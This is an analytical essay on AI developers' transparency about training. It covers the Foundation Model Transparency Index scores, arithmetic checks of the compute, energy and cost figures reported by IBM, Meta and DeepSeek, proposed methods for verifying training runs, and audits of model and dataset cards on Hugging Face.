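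Meta's change is less of a loss than it seems. According to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, the company disclosed 7.38 million hours of work on H100 chips for two Llama 4 models. Chip hours already combine the number of chips with the length of the run, so they are a better guide to compute than the number alone. Meta also gave each chip's peak power as 700 watts, so anyone can estimate the energy:

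7.38 million hours × 0.7 kilowatts ≈ 5.2 million kilowatt-hours.

Meta had not done this multiplication, and the scorers gave it no point for energy because watts measure power. It also got no point for compute, because it had not converted chip hours to FLOP, and none for duration, because it had not given the calendar time. As with Llama 2 in 2023, a careful reader could learn more from Meta's answers than its score suggests.

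Meta's other omissions matter more because readers can't calculate the missing information from anything else. Wan and colleagues found that the company no longer disclosed the stages of training, the purpose of each stage or the instructions it gave to people who produced data. The lack of a technical report for Llama 4 probably accounts for several of Meta's 29 lost points.

Mistral's score fell the most, by 37 points, and its fall is the hardest to interpret. Its upstream points dropped from 15 in 2024 to zero in 2025. Over the same period, Mistral stopped writing its own report, the questions changed, and its flagship went from Mistral 7B, which anyone could download, to the closed Mistral Medium 3. The closed weights are a real reduction in openness, but the other changes make it impossible to say how much of the fall is due to the closed weights.

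Some losses of detail do not appear in the scores. In 2024 AI21 said it had trained Jurassic-2 on 768 Nvidia A100 chips and 2,048 of Google's TPU chips. For Jamba it gave a total of about 1,500 chips of three types, roughly 60% of them from Nvidia. AI21 earned the point both times, though the second answer is vaguer.

Companies also disclosed some information for the first time, so counting only the withdrawals would overstate the decline in openness. For example, eight of the 13 described how they protect their model's weights from theft. Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of these new disclosures. Writer and IBM gave totals for compute, energy and water, but neither makes the most widely used models, and some of the companies that withdrew information do.

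### What the 13 companies disclosed about training

On average, companies earned 9.2 of the 34 upstream points, or 27%. They earned 46% of the points for the model and 49% of those for its use. IBM raised the upstream average by earning all 34 points. The other 12 companies averaged about seven, and the median for all 13 was six.

The next table shows the three largest upstream topics. Data acquisition covers where the data came from and who produced it. Data properties covers the amount of data, its languages and subjects, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether someone else could assemble the same data.

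| Company | Data acquisition (of 12) | Data properties (of 5) | Compute (of 9) | Total score (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12 | 5 | 9 | 95 |
| Writer | 7 | 2 | 9 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 11 | 0 | 2 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| Google | 4 | 0 | 1 | 41 |
| Amazon | 2 | 0 | 1 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 1 | 4 | 32 |
| Meta | 4 | 1 | 2 | 31 |
| Alibaba | 2 | 1 | 1 | 26 |
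| Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Midjourney | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| Average | 31% | 15% | 26% | 40.69 |

Data properties had the lowest average of any large topic in the index, and eight companies scored zero on it. Only IBM, Writer, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba gave the size of their training data. Without IBM, the topic's average would be 8%.

AI21 did well on the sources of its data but earned no points for describing the resulting dataset. It named its public datasets, the product whose users' data it had used and the models that had generated synthetic data. It also disclosed that its in-house annotators work in Israel for between $60,000 and $150,000 a year. Asked about languages, AI21 said the text was 80% English and 20% unknown, according to an internal tool. The scorers gave no point because AI21 had not described the tool. The approximate figure therefore scored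 the same as no answer, even though it gives readers more information.

The average score for compute was 26%, but it would be 12% without IBM and Writer, which earned full marks. Google, Amazon, Alibaba and xAI earned only the point for saying who provided the computing. DeepSeek also gave the length of the final run, the hardware and the division of computing between its teams, while AI21 gave its hardware and Meta its carbon emissions. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the total compute for either the final run or the whole project. Wan and colleagues note that the companies that disclosed least about compute are those that the research group Epoch AI estimates used the most.

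IBM was the only company to name the sources of its licensed data, although journalists have reported many licensing deals by other developers. It was also the only one to release the code for training its model, although five of the companies had released weights.

Wan and colleagues give two reasons for the low upstream scores. Companies facing copyright suits have a reason not to describe their data, and those spending heavily on computing may regard their computing as a competitive advantage. But because some companies disclosed nearly everything and others nothing, Wan and colleagues conclude that openness is largely a choice. Companies are able to make that choice, but the range of scores doesn't show that they would all lose equally by disclosing. IBM's disclosures concern a small model, with about 8 billion parameters, and the company advertises trustworthiness to business customers.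 OpenAI would probably give away more commercially valuable information by answering the same questions about o3.

### How a middling score can include almost nothing about training

OpenAI scored 35, close to the average. It earned 1 point for information about training, 13 for information about the model, and 21 for information about the model's use.

OpenAI earned its one upstream point by naming its web crawler, GPTBot, and explaining how website owners can block it. That helps those owners but doesn't show what GPTBot collected or how much of it went into o3. Most of OpenAI's other answers about training were "Not disclosed" or sentences from its system card that the scorers found too vague.

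Anthropic came fourth overall with 46 points, of which only three were upstream. It earned one for its crawler, one for telling users when it trains on their data, and one for listing the ways it acquires data. OpenAI received nothing for a fairly similar list. Both companies mentioned public information from the internet, third parties, users and paid workers, but Anthropic separated these more clearly and also mentioned its crawler and data generated inside the company. The scorers had a reason for treating the two answers differently, but the comparison shows how small the difference is between one upstream point and three.

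Anthropic would have ranked ninth on the upstream indicators alone. Meta's total was four points below OpenAI's, but Meta earned seven upstream points to OpenAI's one. The total scores rank Anthropic above Google and OpenAI above Meta, but the upstream scores, which cover training, reverse both orders.

This is possible because 66 of the 100 points are for subjects other than training inputs, and large companies already write many of the documents that earn them. All 13 companies published terms of use and a list of permitted and prohibited uses. Anthropic earned all five points for its acceptable use policy and all five for safeguards in products that use its models. OpenAI earned four of the five points for steps to make the model itself safer. These disclosures can be valuable, but the companies have legal and commercial reasons to publish them that do not apply to the contents of a dataset.

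Wan and colleagues observe that five of the largest American developers (Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta) finished near the middle of the index. They suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. If so, the index's equal weights make it easy for them to stay in the middle without disclosing more about training. But the same pattern would appear if the companies weren't aiming for any particular score and simply published what their lawyers and customers asked for.

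### Points for saying that someone else has the information

One new rule covers information that a developer does not have or may not share. For example, a company that rents chips from a cloud provider might not know how much electricity its training run used. It can now earn the energy point by stating what information it lacks and why, and naming the company that holds it. The team made this change partly because of its conversations with developers.

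The standards for five upstream indicators contain this kind of exception. For energy, carbon emissions and water, it applies only if someone else holds the missing information. For payments to licensors, a developer can state that a contract forbids disclosure. For data workers' pay, location and protections, it can state that it does not know them.

AI21 received different scores for similar answers. It earned the point for payments to licensors by writing that its contracts prohibit it from naming its suppliers or what it pays them. It got no point for the same answer to the previous question, which asked who those suppliers were, because that standard allows no exceptions. On energy, AI21 got no point because it linked to its providers' sustainability programmes without explaining which figures it lacked.

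Anthropic also declined to say what it pays for licensed data, but called the information proprietary. Stanford CRFM scored this as zero, explaining that Anthropic had not cited a specific contract. Neither company's answer reveals anything about the size of the payments. Someone with access to the contracts could at least check AI21's reason, but a scorer working from public documents has no such access.

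The 2025 standard gives a developer a point for stating that it does not know the answer. This is reasonable for electricity, because a developer can't report a meter reading it has never seen, and naming the provider tells others where to ask. It is harder to defend for data workers, because a developer chooses its suppliers and can ask what they pay before signing a contract. The rule gives developers a small incentive not to find out, since a developer that asks and then keeps the answer secret gets no point.

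### Waiting for a fourth edition

No 2026 edition of the index appears to have come out by early December 2026, so these are still the latest scores, although they describe models that the companies chose as flagships in May 2025. Wan and colleagues expected the next edition to show more openness about data because the EU's AI Act requires data summaries. They had written the 2025 data indicators to match the categories in the EU's form.

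OpenAI's form for GPT-6 Astra suggests that they were partly right. It names three models that generated synthetic data, whereas OpenAI earned no points on that question for o3. But the top band for text, more than 10 trillion tokens, would probably not earn the point for data size, because the index requires a figure accurate to one significant digit. The form does not cover compute, on which OpenAI earned none of the nine points.

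## Checking the training figures that IBM, Meta and DeepSeek published

IBM's score of 95 in the 2025 index shows that the company answered almost every question, but some of its answers could still be wrong. Outsiders can check a few of them with arithmetic, because the figures for chips, time, energy and cost must be consistent. Meta and DeepSeek have also published enough figures to check this way.

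### IBM: one number behind most of the others

IBM sometimes kept the wording of the index's example answers and changed the numbers. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, the example answer for water use begins "Our model yielded an estimate of 20 ML water". IBM's answer begins the same way, with 2.1 in place of 20. Companies were free to use the examples, so reusing the wording isn't a sign of dishonesty, but the numbers still need checking.

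IBM reports that training Granite 3.0 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, took 832,102 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. IBM calculated most of its other figures for the final run from this one:

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 832,102 hours × 6.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per hour | 5.66 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Energy | 832,102 hours × 0.7 kilowatts × 1.3 for cooling and other overheads | 757 megawatt-hours |
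| Carbon | 757,000 kilowatt-hours × 0.39 kg | 295 tonnes |
| Water | 757,000 kilowatt-hours × 2.83 litres | 2.1 million litres |

IBM's arithmetic is right. But if the number of hours is wrong, all four results are wrong too, and IBM's statement is the only public record of the hours.

The cost figure depends on the same number. IBM put the total at $10 million: $4 million for data processing, $2 million for hyperparameter searches (experiments to find good training settings), $2 million for the final pretraining run and $2 million for post-training. It priced chip time at $2.25 an hour and charged the model a share of work that several models had used. In another answer, IBM divided its compute into 37% for data mixture, 17% for hyperparameter tuning, 16% for pretraining, 16% for post-training and 14% for miscellaneous work. Without the miscellaneous work, that is 86 hours in total for every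 16 hours of pretraining, so the cost should be about

832,102 × (86/16) × $2.25 ≈ $10.1 million.

The same method gives $4.3 million, $2.0 million, $1.9 million and $1.9 million for the four parts, which round to IBM's figures. The two answers therefore agree, but they are not independent evidence. The match also suggests that the $10 million covers only chip time. IBM seems to have left out staff and data purchases, which the index's example answer included.

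Writer, the only other company to earn the point for cost, reported a total of $7 million to $8 million, with $6 million for compute and about $1.5 million for research and development. Wan and colleagues conclude that IBM spent 40% of its money on data, 40% on experimental compute and 20% on the final run, while Writer spent 0%, 20% and 80% on the same categories. That comparison is doubtful because IBM priced its data work in chip hours and Writer did not mention data, so the companies may have counted different things.

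One pair of IBM's answers does not fit together. The company says it used 768 chips over 120 days, which would come to

768 × 120 × 24 ≈ 2.2 million GPU-hours,

more than two and a half times the stated 832,102. If all 768 chips had run without a break, they would have finished in 45 days. The 120 days may include long interruptions, or IBM may have used fewer chips for much of the run. The scorers gave a point for each answer and did not comment on the difference.

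All these figures are for Granite 3.0, although the index scored Granite 3.3, so they leave out any training that IBM added between the two versions. In 2023 the index's team did not let BLOOMZ rely on BLOOM's documents in this way.

Outsiders can check some of IBM's other answers directly by downloading the weights and counting the parameters, finding the public datasets that IBM names, and running its published recipe for filtering web pages. They can also read its training code, but under the index's rule for that point, released code "does not need to match the code used internally". The shares of languages and subjects describe IBM's documents before it chose how much of each to use, not the mixture the model was trained on.

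IBM earned three points for stating that it acquired no new human-generated data, which is much harder to check. It licensed data from Scale, presumably the data-labelling company Scale AI, and its last training stage used reinforcement learning to match human preferences. The statement could still be true if the human judgements already existed, but only someone with access to the data and contracts could confirm that.

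### How fast the chips must have run

The rule of thumb for compute provides a test of GPU-hours. Dividing the compute it gives by the GPU-hours shows the average speed of each chip, which can't exceed the maximum in the manufacturer's specification. The share of that maximum is

u = 6ND / (3600 × H × p),

where N is again the number of active parameters, D the number of tokens, H the number of GPU-hours and p the chip's top speed in FLOP per second.

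The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2.664 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. The H800 and the H100 both have a top speed of about 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual basis for comparison.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | GPU-hours | Speed per chip (trillion FLOP per second) | Share of top speed |
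|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.0 8B | 8 billion | 12 trillion | 0.83 million | 192 | 19% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion | about 40 trillion | 5.0 million | 227 | 23% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | about 22 trillion | 2.38 million | 262 | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 2.664 million | 343 | 35% |

All four results are plausible. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so they never reach their top speed. IBM's result is low, possibly because its software was less efficient or because the hours include other work.

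DeepSeek later published measurements that allow a closer check. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, put the training compute at about 250 billion FLOP per token. The rule of thumb gives 222 billion, partly because it ignores attention. With the higher figure, each chip must have averaged 386 trillion FLOP per second, or 39% of its top speed. Zhao and colleagues measured 385 trillion and 38.94%. They also report that 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, and at that rate the whole dataset would take

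14.8 trillion / 272.8 billion ≈ 54 days,

or about 2.67 million GPU-hours. This is almost exactly what DeepSeek had stated five months earlier. Both documents come from DeepSeek, so the agreement falls short of independent confirmation, but an invented number of hours would probably not have fitted so well.

A crude falsehood would fail this test. If DeepSeek had claimed 400,000 GPU-hours for V3, each chip would have needed to average about 2,280 trillion FLOP per second. An H800 cannot reach that speed even in 8-bit arithmetic, which DeepSeek used for much of the work and which roughly doubles the chip's top speed. Carefully chosen false figures could still pass, because halving both the tokens and the hours leaves u unchanged. Anyone can check the number of parameters in a downloadable model, but nobody outside the company can count the tokens or the hours.

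### Meta's emissions and the missing teacher

Meta's emissions figure for Llama 4 passes a similar test. At the chips' peak power, its 7.38 million GPU-hours imply about 5,170 megawatt-hours. Meta stated emissions of 1,999 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, so the implied rate is

1,999,000 kg / 5,170,000 kilowatt-hours ≈ 0.39 kg per kilowatt-hour.

IBM used the same rate, 0.39 kg per kilowatt-hour, as the average for the American grid. Meta's separate figures for Scout and Maverick, 1,354 and 645 tonnes, also imply this rate. Meta probably calculated the emissions from the hours, the peak power and a grid average, in which case the agreement shows only that its arithmetic was correct. Its figures also allow little for cooling. With IBM's 30% allowance for overheads, the implied rate would fall to 0.30 kg, which would require cleaner electricity than the American average.

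These totals leave out Llama 4 Behemoth. Scout's 5.0 million hours and Maverick's 2.38 million add up to the whole 7.38 million. But Meta says, in its answer on model dependencies published by Stanford CRFM, that it used distillation from Behemoth to train both models. Behemoth has 288 billion active parameters, 17 times as many as either Scout or Maverick, so each token of its training took about 17 times as much compute.

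Meta disclosed Behemoth and labelled the hours as pretraining for two named models. Attributing all of Behemoth's training to its two student models would be unfair if Meta had built it for other uses. But a reader who takes 1,999 tonnes as the footprint of Llama 4 will underestimate it badly, and checking that figure would not reveal the mistake.

### What DeepSeek's models cost

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million. It multiplied the 2.788 million GPU-hours used for pretraining and two shorter later stages by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, and the arithmetic is correct. DeepSeek said the figure excluded "prior research and ablation experiments". In ablation experiments, researchers change or remove one part of a design to see what it does.

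The dispute is mainly about what such a number means. Someone renting the chips would pay roughly that amount to repeat the successful run using the finished recipe. Developing the recipe costs more, and a company that buys its chips has to pay for the whole cluster in advance. DeepSeek also used one of its R1 models to improve V3's reasoning, but V3's total includes only 5,000 GPU-hours for post-training and none for creating that earlier model.

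IBM's and Writer's disclosures give a rough idea of how much experiments can add to the cost of a model. Writer's R&D cost a quarter as much as its compute. At that ratio, V3 would have cost about $7 million. IBM's total was five times the cost of its final pretraining run, a ratio that would put V3 at about $27 million. Neither ratio necessarily applies to DeepSeek, but the range shows that it is hard to estimate the cost of a project from the cost of one run.

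The argument resumed in September 2025, when the journal *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1, a model trained to reason through problems before answering. The company gave the cost as $294,000. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) breaks this down into three parts:

| Work | Chips and time | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, an earlier model that helped produce R1's training data | 512 H800s for 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
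| Creating data for fine-tuning | not broken down | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 H800s for 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

This covers only the cost of turning an existing model into a reasoning model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explains that it comes on top of roughly $6 million for the base model, V3 before its post-training. Together, the successful runs cost about $5.9 million, excluding earlier research.

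Several news reports made the gap with American companies look larger than the evidence supports. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* quotes OpenAI head Sam Altman saying in 2023 that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. Altman was talking about training whole models, so V3's cost would be a closer comparison than R1's. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* attributes the $294,000 to 80 hours on 512 chips, but at $2 per chip-hour that comes to only $82,000. The other $212,000 is for R1-Zero and the fine-tuning data.

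TechSpot also reports that experts doubted the low cost, and that DeepSeek acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100 chips, an older Nvidia model. DeepSeek had used them for early experiments with smaller models, and the $294,000 does not include those experiments. The figures DeepSeek published are consistent, so the stronger objection is to comparing them with an entire company's budget.

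### What peer review added

An earlier version of the R1 paper, from January 2025, gave neither the cost nor the hardware. According to heise online's *Deepseek-R1*, DeepSeek submitted both during *Nature*'s peer review. Reviewers also pressed the company for more detail on its safety tests and on how it had kept test questions out of the training data. A journal has more leverage than the index's researchers, who can only withhold a point, because it can refuse to publish until it gets an answer.

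The supplementary information for *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) also briefly describes the data used to train the base model, V3. DeepSeek says it used only ordinary web pages and e-books, and no synthetic data. It adds that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include synthetic data from OpenAI's models in the final phase of pretraining.

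That admission is useful, but reviewers could not confirm the rest of the account from a description alone. To rule out deliberate use of OpenAI's answers, someone would need to inspect the dataset and the records of how DeepSeek collected it. A later commentary, which its author introduces in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, criticizes the training data as still opaque and the work as hard for outsiders to reproduce. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* also found that the review left questions unanswered.

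### Audits from inside the company

An auditor with access to a company's records could find things that nobody can work out by arithmetic alone. The software that assigns jobs to a cluster normally logs them, so the auditor could add up every run, including failed ones, and compare the total with electricity bills or cloud invoices.

IBM has gone some way towards this by giving the auditing firm Schellman direct access to its training data as part of certification under the international standard ISO 42001. It also gave access to employees of Red Hat, but IBM owns Red Hat. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* presents the certificate as one of the model family's credentials. However, the standard is about how an organisation manages its AI work, and IBM does not say that Schellman recalculated the GPU-hours or the cost.

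VentureBeat (2025) reports that IBM also cryptographically signs its Granite 4.0 models. A signature lets a user confirm that a downloaded file came from IBM and that nobody has altered it since, but it provides no information about the data or computing power used to train the model.

### Proving which training run produced a model

Researchers have proposed ways to check a training run without having to trust the developer's summary. Jia and colleagues formalised one of them in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights and records which data it used between one save and the next. A verifier later picks some of these intervals, starts from the saved weights W at step i, repeats the k steps that followed, and compares the result W′ with the next saved version. The verifier accepts the interval if

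‖W′ᵢ₊ₖ − Wᵢ₊ₖ‖ ≤ δ,

where δ is a small tolerance. Some tolerance is necessary because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips.

Checking a sample is much cheaper than repeating the whole run. For V3, 1% of pretraining would take about 26,600 GPU-hours, or $53,000 at DeepSeek's price. If a developer had faked a share f of the intervals and the verifier always recognised a fake, then m random checks would find at least one with probability

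1 − (1 − f)ᵐ.

If 5% of the intervals were faked, 50 checks would include at least one fake about 92% of the time, though a verifier may not recognise every fake. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites research that found systemic weaknesses in the method, and lists making it resistant to cheating and making it work on very large models as unsolved problems.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a "Proof-of-Training-Data" as any protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. One of the paper's methods makes the developer commit in advance to a random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, so that the developer can't search afterwards for choices that make a false record look right. Another relies on a model being temporarily better at predicting text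 it has just seen. If a saved version of the model shows no such improvement on the data it was supposedly just trained on, the record is suspect. In the paper's experiments, these checks caught all the attacks then known from research on proof-of-learning, though a later attack might still get through.

To check a proof-of-learning, the verifier needs access to the saved weights and the data, which companies treat as trade secrets. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes that a public data trust use proof-of-learning to confirm that a developer trained only on the trust's data, but concedes that commercial concerns could make developers reluctant to hand over the records.

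Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, could remove that obstacle. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit. The developer first commits to a dataset and a set of weights, which fixes both without publishing them, and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. An auditor can later ask for a calculation on the hidden data, and the developer returns the answer with a proof that it is correct. In principle, a company could use this to prove its token count or each language's share of the data without showing anyone the text.

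Such proofs require far more computation than the training they verify, so researchers have mostly worked with small models. One system in the survey proves that a developer followed fairness rules in training a decision tree, which is much simpler than a language model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies the approach to fine-tuning, which needs less compute than pretraining. It also points out that verifying the training is of little use without credible information about the data. A proof that a model was trained on a certain dataset would not show that the dataset's licence label was correct, and such labels are often wrong.

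AI chips could also provide evidence. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that they occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights they are training, so that inspectors could compare it with the developer's records. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a more ambitious design, in which a secure processor beside each chip monitors its work. This design could address the omissions in cost and energy figures, because the hardware would record failed runs as well as successful ones. It would work only if inspectors could account for all of a developer's chips, since the developer could run anything on an unmonitored cluster.

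No frontier developer appears to have publicly used proof-of-learning, a zero-knowledge proof of training or chip monitoring to verify how it trained a model. In 2026 researchers were still formalising and prototyping zero-knowledge proofs of training. R1 is the only prominent model to have gone through peer review. IBM names only one external auditor that has seen its training data, and that auditor worked on a model family far smaller than the leading ones. Outsiders cannot do even the arithmetic checks on the strongest commercial models, because their developers publish neither the number of parameters nor the number of training tokens.

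## Model and dataset cards on Hugging Face: audits of thousands of documents

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has never scored more than 14 companies at once, but far more developers share models on Hugging Face. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) counted 74,970 models there in October 2022, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) counted 1.86 million less than three years later. Nobody can read that many model cards, so researchers use programs to collect and classify them. A program can cover the whole site, but it can detect whether a card has a training section much more easily than whether that section is useful.

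### How to audit a whole site

Liang and colleagues used Hugging Face's public programming interface to list every model and download its card, a plain text file. Their program removed tables, code, links and images, divided the remaining text into sections, and sorted the sections into seven types, including training, evaluation and limitations. It looked for keywords in the text as well as in the headings, because headings alone were unreliable. For example, a training tool called AutoTrain gives a model's carbon emissions under the heading "Model Trained Using AutoTrain".

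Mistakes can enter at each step. The program discards tables, so it misses training data that a developer has listed in one. A keyword search could also mistake a climate model's description of CO2 for a statement about the model's own emissions. Liang and colleagues cite the fact that their program found a category for 89.51% of sections as evidence that the method is reliable, but that figure doesn't show how often the category was right. Someone would have to check a sample by hand to find that out.

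*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) used a stricter method for dataset cards. Its program searched for the exact titles of the five main sections in the Hugging Face community's template. This avoids false matches but misses cards that cover the same subject under another heading. Model cards often use different headings for the same subject. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names in 100 model cards, including 97 for usage information and 38 for training.

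Templates can also make a card look more complete than it is. A program will count an empty section of Hugging Face's dataset template as filled in unless it ignores the "More Information Needed" placeholders.

### What the cards contained

In October 2022, 32,111 of the 74,970 models had a card. That is 42.8%, although the text of the paper gives 44.2%. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The table shows how many cards had each type of section.

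| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Training looks like the best-documented subject, and the only one on which ordinary models nearly match popular ones. The contents of the sections give a different picture. Liang and colleagues used software to group similar sentences within each type of section, then named the groups by hand. Only 32.7% of the training sections had a sentence about the training data. The share of cards that mentioned the data was therefore about

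0.743 × 0.327 ≈ 24%.

More than half of the models had no card, so this is only about 10% of all models. The same calculation gives 71% for the 100 most downloaded models. These popular models were about three times as likely as the average model with a card to mention their data. The fill rates of 81% and 74% don't reflect this difference.

These are rough estimates, since the software can leave out sentences that fit no group. They may also be too high. For example, "Convert all characters to lowercase" counted as a sentence about training data, though it doesn't tell a reader where the text came from.

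The share of cards with a training section rose by about 0.2 percentage points a week, while the share with a limitations section fell by about 0.3. AutoTrain and a similar tool, AutoNLP, produced 542 of the 639 sections on environmental impact by writing the emissions figure into the card after training the model. Software can record emissions automatically, but developers still have to explain why they chose the data.

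Dataset cards had a similar gap between popular and unpopular datasets. Yang and colleagues examined 24,065 datasets in March 2023. Of these, 14,011 had a card, but 6,578 of the cards were empty. The documentation rate is therefore 58.2% if empty cards are included and 30.9% if they are excluded. Datasets with text in their cards received 95.0% of downloads. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with text in their cards, 86.0% had completed all five sections of the template, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded.

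Even in the cards of the 100 most popular datasets, the section on social impact, biases and other limitations made up only 2.1% of the words, compared with 36.2% for the description of the dataset and 33.6% for its structure. Developers of both popular and less popular datasets also wrote little about how they had created them. That part of the template covers the sources, the annotators and any personal information, which are close to the facts that AI companies are asked to disclose for the transparency index. A company that trains on someone else's dataset may be unable to disclose these facts if the dataset's creator never recorded them.

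### Whether a better card attracts more users

Popular models may have fuller cards because their developers have more time and staff, or because good cards attract users. Liang and colleagues ran an experiment to test the second explanation. They chose 42 models that were created in 2021 or 2022, ranked among the 5,000 most downloaded, and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. A co-author who worked at Hugging Face wrote new cards for them. The new cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write.

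The team uploaded 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and the other 16 a week later. It compared each model's average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after. It also tracked 92 similar models whose cards it did not change, to subtract any change in downloads that would have happened anyway.

In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for the models with new cards and 2.4% for the comparison group, so the cards had no visible effect. In the second batch, downloads of the models with new cards rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads in the comparison group did not change significantly.

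Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is unconvincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and should also have reduced downloads in the comparison group. The increase averaged about 12% across all 42 models, and most of it came from the 16 in the second batch. Better cards may attract users, but this experiment is too small to show that they do.

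Downloads also don't measure whether people understood the models any better. A card that an outsider writes can generally only bring together facts that the developer has already made public.

### Cards for modified models

According to Laufer and colleagues, about 67% of models on Hugging Face had a card by 2025, and around 610,000 did not. The median card had about 238 words, but a few very long cards, including one of about 2.8 million words, raised the mean to 436.

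Many models on Hugging Face are modified versions of other models. Laufer and colleagues compared each modified model's card with the card of the model it came from, using links that developers had recorded. On average, the modified model's card was about 5,000 characters shorter, or roughly half as long. About 30% of modified models had cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". These phrases appeared in the cards of fine-tuned models and adapters (small sets of extra weights), but not in those of merged or compressed models, which suggests that fine-tuning software inserts them.

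A short card can be reasonable if the developer changed little and links to the original. But some chains of modifications are nearly 40 steps long, and a reader who wants to know about the original training data may have to follow every link back to the first model. One missing or vague card can prevent them from getting there. The index's team had faced the same problem with a shorter chain, from BLOOMZ back to BLOOM.

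*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), another study of models on Hugging Face, used annotators who all had a strong background in computer science. When the cards were not enough, they also searched papers and code repositories to establish basic facts, such as whether a model came from another model and whether its training datasets were public and fully documented. A program that reads only the card would miss anything the developer had published elsewhere.

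### Labels that are present but wrong

A licence is one of the easiest facts to record, because the developer can choose it from a list. In 2023 Longpre and colleagues checked the licences of more than 1,800 text datasets for the Data Provenance Initiative, a project by legal and machine-learning researchers. They found that on popular hosting sites more than 70% of licences were missing and error rates were above 50%. An audit that only checks whether the licence field is filled in would count wrong licences as good documentation. A developer who trusts a wrong licence could train a commercial model on data whose creators had forbidden commercial use.

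Changes to model licences suggest similar errors. Laufer and colleagues found that the licence differed in about 15% of 320,065 recorded links between a model and a modified version. The changes usually went from a restrictive licence to a permissive one. Google's licence for Gemma, for example, requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include a copy of the agreement, and prohibits certain uses. Developers who changed it most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such restrictions.

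Laufer and colleagues say that these changes might break the original terms, but they did not examine each model's legal position. Some changes may be lawful, especially where the original licence was permissive. Still, a user who reads only the modified model's card could easily believe that the Gemma restrictions no longer apply.

Hugging Face gives developers a standard format for reporting carbon emissions, with fields for the amount in grams, the source of the figure, the type of training, the location and the hardware. For *The Hidden AI Race*, Agarwal and Chakraborti (2025) collected cards for models first uploaded between January 2019 and June 2024. They discarded many because the developers had not supplied the required information. After they also removed statistical outliers, their analysis covered only 782 models.

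Agarwal and Chakraborti recovered some missing figures by searching for sentences about environmental impact and asking OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract any emissions value. When they compared the extracted values with those in the standard field, many had the same number but different units. If a developer writes "5 kilograms" in the text and enters 5 in the field for grams, the field is wrong by a factor of 1,000. Counting completed fields with a program wouldn't reveal this error. They corrected the field to match the text, which is sensible, although the mistake could also be in the text.

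### Scoring documents with language models

Language models can classify text by meaning as well as by keyword, so they could help to separate specific answers from vague ones. Mamirov and colleagues built a system that searches the web for documents about a model and gives them to three language models. Each language model classifies the documentation on a subject as detailed, mentioned or absent, and the system uses the majority label. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3.

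A majority vote can correct occasional mistakes. If each language model is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, then at least two of the three will be right with probability

3p² − 2p³.

With p = 0.8, this is about 90%. But all three models are given the same search results, so their mistakes are not independent. If the search misses a technical report, all three will probably label the information "absent", and the majority vote will be wrong too. Mamirov and colleagues say that the system worked on many types of model and document, but that doesn't show how often its labels match those of a careful human reader.

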